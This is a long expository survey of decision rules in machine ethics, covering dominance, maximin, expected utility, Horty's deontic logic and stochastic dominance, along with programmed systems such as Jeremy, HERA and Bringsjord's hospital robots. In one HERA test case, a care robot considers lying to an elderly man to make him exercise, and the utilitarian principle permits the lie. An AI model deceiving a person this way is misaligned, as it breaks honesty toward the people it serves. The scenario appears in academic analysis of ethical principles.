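Ten miners are stuck in one of two shafts while floodwater rises. Rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners survive. If they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns. The case goes back to Regan, and Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, turned it into a well-known puzzle. In terms of miners saved:

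| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Worst outcome | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think the rescuers should block neither shaft. Blocking neither is certain to be the wrong act under OAU, where acts are judged with hindsight. If the miners were in A, blocking A would have saved one more life, and the same goes for B.

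Dominance rules out none of the acts here. Blocking either shaft is the best act in one column but worse than blocking neither in the other. A rescuer who avoids only dominated acts may therefore guess which shaft to block and risk ten lives.

Two other rules give the expected answer. Maximin selects the act whose worst outcome is best, which is blocking neither. Maximizing expected utility gives the same answer at even odds. If $p$ is the probability that the miners are in A, then blocking A saves $10p$ miners on average, blocking B saves $10(1-p)$, and blocking neither saves 9, so blocking neither is best when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The two rules give different answers when the evidence is good. If the rescuers are 99% sure of A, blocking A saves 9.9 miners on average, but maximin still requires them to block neither.

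The case is also a puzzle about the word "if". Pruss (2011), in *The Miner Puzzle*, sets out the conflicting claims. The miners are in A or in B. If they are in A, we should block A, and if they are in B, we should block B. Yet neither "we should block A" nor "we should block B" is true. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid. Silk, in *Evidence Sensitivity in Weak Necessity Deontic Modals*, replies that the standard semantics for "ought" can accommodate the same judgements.

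Horty's conditional obligations already allow all five claims to be true together, if we treat the miners' location as a state. Given that the miners are in A, blocking A is the only optimal act. Without that assumption, it is one of three optimal acts, so the rescuers have no obligation to perform it. They also have no obligation to leave both shafts open, although most people wanted the answer to be that they do.

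### Too few obligations

Paul McNamara thinks this weakness also affects ordinary cases. Suppose a man ought to keep an appointment and can get there only by driving. At every junction on the way, another driver could run a red light and kill him. Staying at home would be better if that happened, so driving doesn't dominate staying at home, and under DAU he has no obligation to keep the appointment. Most obligations that other people could prevent someone from meeting disappear under DAU for the same reason.

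Maximin makes matters worse, because it obliges him to stay at home. It would also have the hospital robot help Ben (worst total 4) instead of Ann (worst total 0), even if the nurse were almost certain to look in on Ben and relieving Ann's pain were worth a thousand units. In its simplest form, maximin can also rank a dominated act equal to the act that dominates it. For example, if a gamble pays $10 or $5 and declining it pays $5, both acts have a worst outcome of $5. Paul Bartha, who has built several decision rules into Horty's models, avoids the tie by using maximin only for pairs of acts that dominance leaves unranked, but the resulting rule is still too cautious.

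Leaving reckless drivers out of the model doesn't help to answer McNamara, because whoever decides that a danger is remote enough to leave out has already made a rough judgement of probability. A conditional obligation to keep the appointment if nobody runs a light doesn't help either, since the man can't know beforehand whether anybody will.

McNamara grants that Horty may be right about what is reasonable for someone who knows only what is in the table, but he objects that people rarely know so little. They usually have no numerical probabilities for what other drivers will do, but they don't treat every possibility alike. They must be relying on something other than dominance alone that still falls short of calculating expected utility. Until somebody identifies it, we can't tell whether it would extend Horty's theory or replace it.

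### A thin layer of probability

Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, adapted his ordering of acts from the study of choice under uncertainty. He doubted that probabilities of other agents' choices are available, or even meaningful. That doubt hardly applies to a coin or a pair of dice, so Bartha adds probabilities to Horty's models for such chance mechanisms.

If somebody will toss a coin whether or not the agent bets, the model treats the coin as a state. If the agent's bet triggers the toss, the model gives the probability of each outcome given the act and any states. Treating the coin as another agent can't handle this second case.

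Values may still vary within an outcome, because later events also matter. Suppose a fair coin decides a bet. Winning leaves the agent with at least 9, losing leaves at least 2, and declining leaves exactly 5. The bet has no exact expected value, but its expected value can't be lower than

$$0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5.5,$$

so in Bartha's extension the agent ought to bet. Dominance alone yields no obligation here, and maximin yields the opposite one.

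Such an extension preserves every obligation in DAU and may add new ones. An agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal acts guarantee, and a rule that keeps every dominance ranking while adding others can only remove acts from the optimal set. The remaining acts still guarantee everything the full set did, and may share further results. For this reason Bartha regards Horty's theory as a weak decision theory on which stronger ones can build.

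But Bartha restricts his probabilities to well-understood mechanisms, such as dice, and notes that chances estimated from observed frequencies fall outside the model. McNamara's other drivers are not such a mechanism, so anyone who wants an obligation to keep the appointment must apply accident statistics to the drivers on this particular road. That seems reasonable for a crowd of strangers, but Horty's doubt is more persuasive for one nurse who is deciding, for her own reasons, which patient to visit.

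An agent facing an opponent whose choice has no known probability can choose its own act at random. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first wins $1 if the sides match and loses $1 if they don't. Neither dominance nor maximin ranks heads above tails or tails above heads. If the first player tosses a fair coin to decide, the expected result is zero whatever the other does, but an opponent can exploit any other mixture of heads and tails. Bartha defines an obligation to pick the mixture with the best guaranteed expectation, but only for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and few moral problems are like that. In the miners case, tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block would save five miners on average wherever they are, while blocking neither saves nine.

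### Three bets on a hidden coin

The miners' table treated their location as a state. Horty's original definitions don't permit this, because his states are choices that other agents make at the same time as the agent. The miners went underground hours ago, so their location is already settled when the rescuers choose, and the table has only one column. If the miners are in A, DAU requires the rescuers to block A, even though nobody on the surface knows where they are.

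Horty later devised three puzzles that isolate this problem, and *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* works through them. In each, someone has put a coin on a table and covered it. An agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in what refraining pays.

Suppose refraining pays €5. If the coin is heads up, betting on heads is the only optimal act, and if it is tails up, betting on tails is. Either way, the agent ought to bet. The agent can work this out without seeing the coin, so it knows that it ought to bet, even though a bet may leave it with nothing.

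If refraining pays €10, the sensible choice is to refrain, since that guarantees the top prize. But whichever way the coin lies, the correct bet also pays €10 and is equally optimal, so the agent has no obligation to refrain.

If refraining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win, because the only optimal act is a winning bet. But it can't knowingly win, because it can't tell which bet that is. "Ought implies can" still holds in Horty's sense, since one of the available acts guarantees a win, just as anyone can pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down pack.

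Horty and Pacuit (2017) responded in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* by adding types of action to the models. Betting on heads when the coin is heads up and betting on heads when it is tails up are different acts with different results, but both are of the same type. An agent is able to achieve something, in the sense that takes its knowledge into account, if there is an available type of action that it knows will achieve it.

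This resolves the puzzles, but *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* points out that agents in Horty's revised models can't know which act they are performing. The models also require situations that an agent can't tell apart to offer the same types of action, and no finite list of axioms can express that requirement in the logic. *Doing without action types* (2021) later showed that a formalism without types can reproduce the same analyses of ability.

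### Objective and subjective obligations

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, keep Horty's obligation, call it objective, and add a subjective one beside it. The subjective obligation compares acts at every moment that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. Write $m' \sim m$ if the agent can't tell $m'$ from $m$, and $[K]^{m'}$ for the act at $m'$ that the agent can't tell from $K$. In the version that also allows for other agents' choices,

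$$K \preceq_s K' \iff [K]^{m'} \cap S \le [K']^{m'} \cap S \text{ for every } m' \sim m \text{ and every } S \in State^{m'}_\alpha.$$

In effect, whatever the agent doesn't know becomes another column of the table. An agent subjectively ought to see to whatever all the undominated acts guarantee in every one of those columns. Applied to the hidden coin, the two definitions give these results:

| Refraining pays | Objectively, the agent ought to | Subjectively, the agent ought to |
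|---|---|---|
| €5 | bet correctly | (no obligation to bet or refrain) |
| €10 | end up with €10, by the right bet or by refraining | refrain |
| €0 | bet correctly | bet, on either side |

Neither kind of obligation implies the other. When refraining pays €5, the agent has an objective obligation to bet but no subjective one. When refraining pays €10, the agent has a subjective obligation to refrain but no objective one. An agent always knows its subjective obligations and can knowingly fulfil them, so a machine can use them to choose an act. Objective obligations are more useful to an investigator, who may find that a doctor ought to have stopped a patient's bleeding but excuse the doctor for not knowing how.

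The subjective obligation fixes Horty's treatment of knowledge but keeps dominance, so McNamara's objection still applies. The miners case has the same structure as the gambling case, except that refraining, which here means blocking neither shaft, has a value of 9 instead of 5. Under the subjective obligation, the rescuers may still block either shaft.

To go further, the logic has to represent how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines a third obligation: an agent ought to bring about a result when all the acts that maximise expected utility, according to the agent's own beliefs, guarantee that result. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's EAU also uses expected utility, but for learning agents.

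Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has eaten nothing for eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before arriving, but a mistake in the chart leads the anaesthetist to believe the patient's stomach is empty. The anaesthetist gives the drug, and the patient dies.

Suppose an operation on an empty stomach is worth 10, a death −100 and a delay −5. The three obligations then differ. Objectively, she ought to withhold the drug, because the patient has eaten. Given what she knows, neither act dominates, because she can't rule out that the chart is wrong. Given what she believes, she ought to give the drug, because she is certain it will lead to the outcome worth 10.

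The logic represents full belief as probability 1, so an anaesthetist who is certain that the patient has not eaten gives probability 0 to the patient having eaten. If she then discovers that the patient has eaten, she cannot use the usual formula for conditional probability to update her beliefs, because it would divide by 0. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore take conditional probabilities as basic, so that an agent can revise even a belief it was certain of.

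Their definition gives the right answer for the miners at even odds. It also makes an obligation depend on what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is justified. The anaesthetist had a chart to justify her belief, but the formula would yield the same obligation if she had guessed. A robot that is wrongly certain that Ben is asleep ought, by this definition, to leave him alone. An investigator deciding whether anyone is to blame would also have to ask how the agent formed its beliefs.

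### Stochastic dominance

If probabilities are available, an agent can use them without averaging. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Writing $V(a)$ for the uncertain value of act $a$, the first condition for $a$ to dominate $b$ is

$$P(V(a) \ge x) \ge P(V(b) \ge x) \text{ for every } x.$$

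Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates stochastic dominance with two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads, the other pays $2 on tails, and otherwise both pay nothing. Ordinary dominance can't rank them, because each pays more on one side of the coin. But both have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2, so the tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket.

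It is hard to find a reason to choose the heads ticket. If the other ticket were reprinted to pay $2 on heads, its chances would stay the same, and it would dominate the heads ticket in the ordinary sense. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits stochastically dominated options. Expected utility theory doesn't permit them when expected values are finite. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) includes a proof that the dominating option has at least as high an expected value.

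Most philosophers treat avoiding stochastically dominated acts as a minimum requirement. Tarsney proposes that it is the only one, so that an act is permissible exactly when no alternative stochastically dominates it. Nick Bostrom calculated that if the future has even a 1% chance of containing $10^{52}$ lives, then a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction has a higher expected value than saving billions of people now. Maximizing expected utility would therefore require an agent to choose the reduction. Tarsney finds this implausible and thinks that pursuing such a small chance is optional.

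Taken alone, his rule seems far too permissive. It doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option is slightly more likely to save at least 10. In the miners case, if the miners are more likely to be in shaft A, the rule forbids blocking shaft B but allows blocking shaft A.

Tarsney answers that an agent who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about everything its choice doesn't affect. This background uncertainty can make one act stochastically dominate another when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose each miner saved counts as one unit, and the value of everything else varies around some middle level. The chance that it exceeds that level by at least $y$ units is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-y/10}$, and the chance that it falls short by at least $y$ units is the same. We can then compare, for example, how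 likely each act is to bring the overall total to at least 10 units above the middle.

| | Ignoring the background | Including the background |
|---|---|---|
| Block A (even odds) | 50% | 34% |
| Block neither | 0% | 45% |

To reach a total of 10 units, rescuers who block neither shaft need only 1 from the background, because they already have 9. If they block A, they need either nothing more or another 10, with equal probability. Blocking neither also gives them a better chance of reaching every other total, so it now stochastically dominates both alternatives, and even a risk-seeking rescuer has to choose it.

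Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value dominates one with a lower expected value if there is enough background uncertainty and extreme background values do not become rare too quickly. The smaller the probability on which an option's advantage depends, the more background uncertainty it needs to dominate. His rule can therefore require ordinary good bets while leaving Bostrom's long shot optional.

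The drawback is that whether the rescuers may block a shaft depends partly on uncertainty about distant events they cannot influence. Tarsney admits that this looks implausible at first and defends it at length. An act utilitarian has to take such uncertainty into account, because total welfare includes everyone's. A ward robot whose value function counts only Ann and Ben faces much less of this uncertainty, so the rule might permit it to take reckless gambles. The rule also needs probabilities, so it is a middle course between dominance and expected utility only for agents that have them.

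### Uncertainty between moral theories

An agent can know all the facts and still not know which moral theory is true. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, examines whether dominance can help if moral theories take the place of states. William MacAskill formulated the basic principle, which is that an agent should choose one act over another if some theories it finds at all credible favour that act and none favours the other.

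Suppose a robot's designer thinks act utilitarianism is probably true but gives some credence to a theory on which promises matter in themselves. If keeping and breaking a promise would produce the same total welfare, then under the dominance principle the robot should keep it. If breaking the promise would produce slightly more welfare, the theories disagree and the principle gives no answer, however confident the designer is in either theory.

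Such disagreement is common even where one option looks morally safe. A person may think that eating meat could be wrong and that declining it could not, yet also give credence to views on which non-moral reasons, such as enjoyment, make eating meat the better choice overall. One such view is enough to block the argument that the person should decline meat because doing so is morally safe.

Jacob Ross applied dominance to moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. If someone is 99% sure of nihilism and gives the remaining 1% to a theory that favours steering a runaway trolley left, they should steer left, because nihilism gives no reason to steer right. However, MacAskill showed that the basic dominance principle can produce cyclic preferences when theories treat some options as incomparable. For example, one theory may rank A above B, another B above C and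 a third C above A, with each treating the remaining option as incomparable to the other two. The principle then requires the agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

To fix this, MacAskill requires every theory that doesn't favour the first act to rank the two acts as equal. Ross's argument would then fail, because nihilism ranks nothing as equal. Tarsney rescues the argument with John Broome's definition of equality. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. Any two options meet this definition under nihilism, because nothing is better or worse than anything else, but incomparable options in the circular case do not meet it.

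A deeper problem is that nihilism also denies that anyone should follow a dominance principle, so an agent who is nearly sure of nihilism would be acting on a principle it thinks is almost certainly false. Tarsney responds that the principle binds agents whether or not they believe it, a view many philosophers reject.

The same reasoning could leave no room for optional generosity. Someone unsure whether giving 5% of their income to charity is a duty or merely admirable has some reason to give, and if no credible theory makes keeping the money the better choice, dominance requires giving. Tarsney concludes that dominance is not sufficient on its own even in cases like these, though he expects any good theory of moral uncertainty to agree with much of what it implies.

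Probabilities extend its reach here too. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, imagines having tickets to a big game and a vague memory of promising to help a friend paint her house. He assumes an absolute duty to keep promises, represented by infinite values:

| | Promised | Didn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

Helping stochastically dominates going to the game exactly when the probability of a promise is at least 0.5. Helping is then at least as likely as the game to be worth 20 or more, and it can't be worth less than 5. The same table applies if he remembers the conversation perfectly but was on strong painkillers at the time and doubts that such a promise binds. Stochastic dominance therefore gives a believer in absolute duties a threshold that isn't arbitrary.

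The threshold depends on treating a kept promise as supremely good and a broken one as supremely bad. If keeping the promise merely avoids a wrong, helping is worth 5 in both columns. Only going to the game can then yield 20, so helping doesn't dominate unless he is certain that he promised. Even at a 99% chance that he promised, stochastic dominance would allow him to go to the game.

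## How have these criteria been programmed into machines?

The hospital robot's table already contained the numbers it needed. A program that applies act utilitarianism or dominance also needs someone to supply the acts, the outcomes and their values, and programs differ considerably in how much they then compute.

### Jeremy

Jeremy, a program from about 2004 that shares Bentham's first name, gets everything from its user. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version on which welfare is pleasure. The user types in an act and the name of someone it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy turns the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the levels of likelihood into 0.8 ("very likely"), 0.5 ("somewhat likely") and 0.2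 ("not very likely"). After the user has done this for every person and every act, it computes

$$\text{net pleasure}(a) = \sum_i \text{pleasure}_i(a) \times \text{likelihood}_i(a)$$

and displays the act with the highest total, or all of them if there is a tie.

Suppose a nurse uses Jeremy to decide what the hospital robot should do. She thinks Ann is very likely to find the medicine very pleasurable, Ben is very likely to find being helped somewhat pleasurable, and Ben is somewhat likely to have a very unpleasant fall if he isn't helped. Leaving Ann as she is counts as 0.

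| | Ann | Ben | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take medicine to Ann | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 | 0.6 |
| Help Ben | 0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stay on the dock | 0 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 | −1 |

Jeremy recommends helping Ben. If the nurse instead calls a fall "not very likely", the total for going to Ann rises to 1.2 and Jeremy recommends helping Ann.

This is an expected-utility calculation with very coarse inputs. In the example, going to Ann is better whenever the chance of a fall is below 0.4. A nurse who puts the chance at 0.35 has to round it to 0.2 or 0.5, and if she rounds up, Jeremy gives the wrong answer by her own estimate. The pleasure scale also stops at −2, so a bad headache and a fatal fall may get the same number. According to CogSci Summaries, a later article by two of Jeremy's designers gives a fuller formula that multiplies intensity, duration and probability for each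 person affected.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, since it would calculate strictly, consider every act it was given and treat everyone impartially. That seems right, but these are the easiest parts of applying the theory. Jeremy can't detect that Ben is about to get up, or suggest phoning a second nurse.

Its designers gave it up for a different reason. They thought the theory was consistent, told an agent what to do in every case and could be made practical, but conflicted with ethicists' intuitions because it can permit violating someone's rights to produce more total pleasure. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty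 is stronger, so the designers' next program, MedEthEx, learned one from examples. It advises a health worker whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. For each option, the user rates how far it satisfies or violates three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. There are 18 possible cases, and after training on four of them, MedEthEx had a principle that covered the rest. The program doesn't add up pleasure, but people still have to supply the ratings, and it can learn only from cases where ethicists already agree.

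### Two robots in intensive care

Jeremy calculates what is right from values. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, instead want a robot to perform an act only if it can prove that the act is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. They write these codes using Horty's "ought to see to it that" and "sees to it that" operators, with Murakami's axioms.

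Their example is set in a hospital in 2020, then fourteen years away. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the life support without permission, to provide organs for five other people. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The two choices lead to four outcomes, which Bringsjord and colleagues rank with plus and minus signs instead of numbers:

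| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 continues life support | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| R1 ends life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

The program takes each of four candidate codes in turn and tries to prove that the best outcome will come about if the robots follow that code.

| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
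| J | end life support | (no instruction) | No |
| J* | end life support | delay the drug | No |
| O | (no instruction) | give the drug on time | No |
| O* | continue life support | give the drug on time | Yes |

J and J* fail because they require R1 to end life support. O fails because it is incomplete. It allows the best outcome but gives R1 no instruction, so it does not prevent R1 from ending life support. A designer who only checked that a code never required anything bad would have approved O, but requiring a proof exposes the gap.

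The proof needs one more assumption, because agents in Horty's logic can violate their obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots fulfil every "stringent" obligation, meaning one that a robot ought to see to it that it has. Under Murakami's axioms, every obligation is stringent, because an agent's obligations are settled and whatever is settled is obligatory. The assumption therefore means that the robots always do what they should. It must be a claim about how engineers have built these robots, since a law of the logic would rule out broken obligations altogether.

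All the ethics in the example comes from the codes. The program doesn't derive R1's obligation from the values of outcomes, and Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure those values. If the hospital's managers had marked the bottom right cell as best, the same procedure would have selected J*.

Horty's DAU could have yielded both obligations in O* from the ranking alone, without any code. If one treats the four ranks as the values of histories, continuing life support dominates ending it, because it is better whether R2 gives the drug on time (+!! against −!) or delays it (− against −!!). Giving the drug on time dominates delaying it in the same way. The obligations would then depend on the ranking. If outcomes were ranked by the number of people who survive, ending life support would dominate, since it saves five people and kills one whatever R2 does.

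Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge several limits. One is that people will fail in their duties even if robots don't, and standard deontic logic handles such failures poorly. They illustrate this with a puzzle from Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't perform it. These statements seem consistent, but in standard deontic logic they imply both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. Horty's conditional obligations can avoid this contradiction, because "he ought not to tell, given that he doesn't operate" does not become an unconditional "he ought not to tell" when he fails to operate.

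In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues derive obligations from a ranking of outcomes. They combine Horty's operator with a second one for rule-based duties, in a general-purpose reasoning system called IDP. However, their definition of a better act compares all the possible outcomes of one act with all those of the other, without first dividing the outcomes by state. This is the overcautious ordering that Horty improved on. It could not rank going to Ann above staying on the dock.

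### HERA and the lying robot

A designer who can't decide between moral theories can program several and compare their verdicts. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents software that does this, along with a talking robot called IMMANUEL that explains the results. It gives three reasons for including several principles: more people may accept an act that satisfies all of them, a robot can hesitate and ask for help when the principles conflict, and different robots can have different moral outlooks.

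HERA represents a situation as a network of causes and effects. The modeller lists the available acts and their possible consequences, states which facts cause which others, gives each act and consequence a value, and records what the agent intends by each act. The software then tests each act against a principle written as a logical formula.

In one of its test cases, a care robot is supposed to get an unmotivated elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. The robot considers telling him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. The lie would give him a false belief, which would motivate him to exercise and so become healthy. A false belief has a value of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. The robot intends only his health.

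| Principle | Lie | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | forbidden | not applicable |

The utilitarian principle adds the values, which gives 5 − 1 = 4 for lying and −5 for not lying. The robot must therefore lie, and would still have to unless the false belief were worse than −10.

HERA's Pareto principle forbids an act if another one dominates it, but it compares acts consequence by consequence instead of state by state or person by person. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health and worse for the truth of his beliefs, so neither act dominates the other. Like dominance over states, the principle doesn't use the sizes of the values, so it would permit both acts even if the lie saved his life.

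The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas and concerns acts with both good and bad effects. HERA permits such an act if it meets five conditions:

1. The act is not bad in itself.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends some good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences are good on balance.

The lie meets every condition except the fourth, because the robot improves Mr Smith's health by making him believe something false. The lie would still fail that condition even if it made him much healthier.

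Not lying is harder to classify. Lindner and colleagues call it permissible under double effect in their discussion, but their table of verdicts marks the principle as not applicable, because refraining causes nothing in the model. A programmer has to settle this. If a robot applied the five conditions mechanically, doing nothing would fail because it produces no good consequence that the robot could intend, and the robot would then have no permitted act.

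To test the fourth condition, HERA removes the bad event from the model and checks whether the good result still occurs. It uses the same kind of test to decide what an act causes. In another of its cases, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people on board unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this because the man would have drowned anyway, which means that throwing him overboard doesn't count as a cause of his death. Many people would reject that reasoning even if they accepted the verdict.

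Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a different test for whether one event is a means to another. They remove the people and things involved in the first event and ask whether the second still happens. If someone throws a stone at a window and it breaks, the throw was a means to the breakage because the window would not break without the stone. They admit that the test works less naturally when the two events involve the same objects, because removing the window also removes the thing that would break.

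Their program uses an automated theorem prover. Designers can apply it to a system they have already built, even a neural network, if the system provides information such as the values it assigns to effects. Act utilitarianism would require only those values and the expected effects. Double effect also requires the system's intentions, which are much harder to identify in a network that nobody programmed to have intentions.

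### Uncertainty about what is good

Lindner and colleagues also extend HERA to handle uncertainty about which consequences are good. They borrow a deliberately absurd problem in which a robot can either bake a cake or kill three people and has no information about whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. A cake is worth 1 or −1 and the deaths are worth 3 or −3, and the robot initially gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. It then observes people's reactions. People praise something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it isn't, and the reverse holds for condemnation. After each observation, the robot updates the probability of each combination and adds up the probabilities of those in which a principle permits an act.

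| | Baking permitted (utilitarian) | Baking permitted (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| After condemnation of a death | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The praise doesn't change the utilitarian figures, because they depend on whether baking is better than killing. If deaths are good, killing is better even if cakes are good too.

These figures don't account for how much is at stake. After the praise, the robot assigns an 80% probability to a cake being good, so baking has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It still assigns equal probabilities to deaths being good and bad, so killing has an expected value of 0. A robot that maximised expected value would already bake the cake, whereas one that went by the probability of being permitted would be undecided.

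### Comparing consequentialist principles

HERA compares utilitarianism with rival principles under which means and intentions matter. Principles based only on consequences can also conflict with each other. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) wrote five such principles as rules in a logic program. They defined good consequences in a separate module so that they could replace the definition without changing the principles.

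They tested the rules on a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments for groups of 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20. Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cures depend on organs from the patients who die. In one version, the good is helpfulness, so each cure counts as 1 and each death as −1. In the other, the good is respect for the right to life, so everyone who survives counts as 1, cured or not.

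| Principle | Permitted if the good is helpfulness | Permitted if the good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid acts with only bad effects | all three | all three |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits must not be smaller than costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |

Under act utilitarianism, the choice changes from Gamma to Alpha when the good changes from helpfulness to the right to life. With helpfulness, the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. With the right to life, they are 60, 50 and 40. The same line of code selects the highest total in both versions.

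The rule-utilitarian verdict depends heavily on a different choice by the programmers. They put all three treatments under a single rule, that of giving uncertain cures. The program permits every act under a rule whose total is not negative. With helpfulness as the good, the total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so the program permits even Alpha. It would forbid Alpha if Alpha had its own rule. The test is also weaker than rule utilitarianism, which requires the best rule, not just one that does more good than harm.

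Individual cases like this show that principles differ, but a designer might want to know what each one guarantees in general. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) checks five principles against 15 properties, seven of them adapted from the theory of voting and choice. Each principle takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones. Utilitarianism returns the plans with the best final state. Hedonism, as the paper defines it, returns any plan that leaves things better than they were at the start. The other three concern harm: one forbids causing new harm, one requires removing existing harm, and one combines the two. They excuse a harm only if every available plan results in it.

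Of the five, only utilitarianism permits at least one plan whenever any are available. In the example, a robot is in a burning building. If it doesn't evacuate the employees at once, they will get hurt, and if it doesn't put out the fire at once, the building will suffer more damage. When both count as harms, the rule against new harm permits the plans that start with evacuation, and the rule about removing harm permits the plans that start with the fire. The combined rule permits nothing, because the robot could have avoided either harm, but not both. Hedonism also permits nothing, because no plan leaves things better than they were at the start. The robot has to do something, so always permitting a plan is an advantage of ranking plans over setting conditions that each plan must meet.

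Limarga and colleagues did not include dominance, but their properties help to compare it with utilitarianism. Like utilitarianism, dominance always permits at least one act when finitely many are available. It lacks another property that utilitarianism has, which they name after the economist Kenneth Arrow. When options become unavailable but some permissible ones remain, exactly those should be permissible. Suppose the hospital robot could also help Ben clumsily, for a total of 3 whether or not the nurse looks in. Helping him properly yields 4 in both cases, so it dominates clumsy help, but going to Ann (10 or 0) does not. If the robot's lifting arm breaks and it can no longer help Ben properly, dominance permits both remaining options, although only going to Ann was permissible before. A robot that maximised expected utility at even odds would go to Ann with or without a working arm.

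### How hard are the calculations?

All of this is quick with three acts and two patients, but it becomes difficult when the robot has to judge a plan, meaning a sequence of acts. Judging each act separately doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a good plan can include steps that make things worse at first. When a robot walks away from a patient to fetch a drug, it makes things slightly worse for a minute, and a utilitarian program that evaluated this step alone would forbid it.

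Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, worked out in 2019 how hard it is to check a given plan against several principles:

| Principle | What would make the plan impermissible | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | an act in the plan that is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | a final harm that would be absent if the agent had left out some of the acts | co-NP-complete |
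| Double effect | mainly, a harm that served as a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | any reachable final state with a higher total | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Here a program reads through the plan once. For a co-NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed violation, but finding one may require searching a huge number of combinations. Several acts can cause a harm together, so the program may have to consider leaving out each possible subset of the plan's acts, and a plan with 20 acts has over a million subsets. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and computer scientists widely believe they are harder.

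The utilitarian check is the hardest of these because a program must show that no other plan gives a better result. This is as hard as planning itself. To prove it, take any planning problem and add two switches, each worth one unit. The agent can flip the first at any time but can flip the second only after solving the original problem. Flipping only the first switch yields one unit, so that plan is permissible exactly when the agent cannot reach two units, meaning the original problem has no solution. A fast method for judging plans by utilitarian standards would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether any given planning problem can be solved.

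Checking whether a plan is undominated is at least as hard as the utilitarian check, because when there is only one state, a plan is undominated exactly when no other plan has a better result.

These results concern the hardest cases and assume that the modeller has supplied the values. Only the plan's final state counts, so if a patient is in pain halfway through and comfortable at the end, the pain counts only if the modeller adds a fact to record it.

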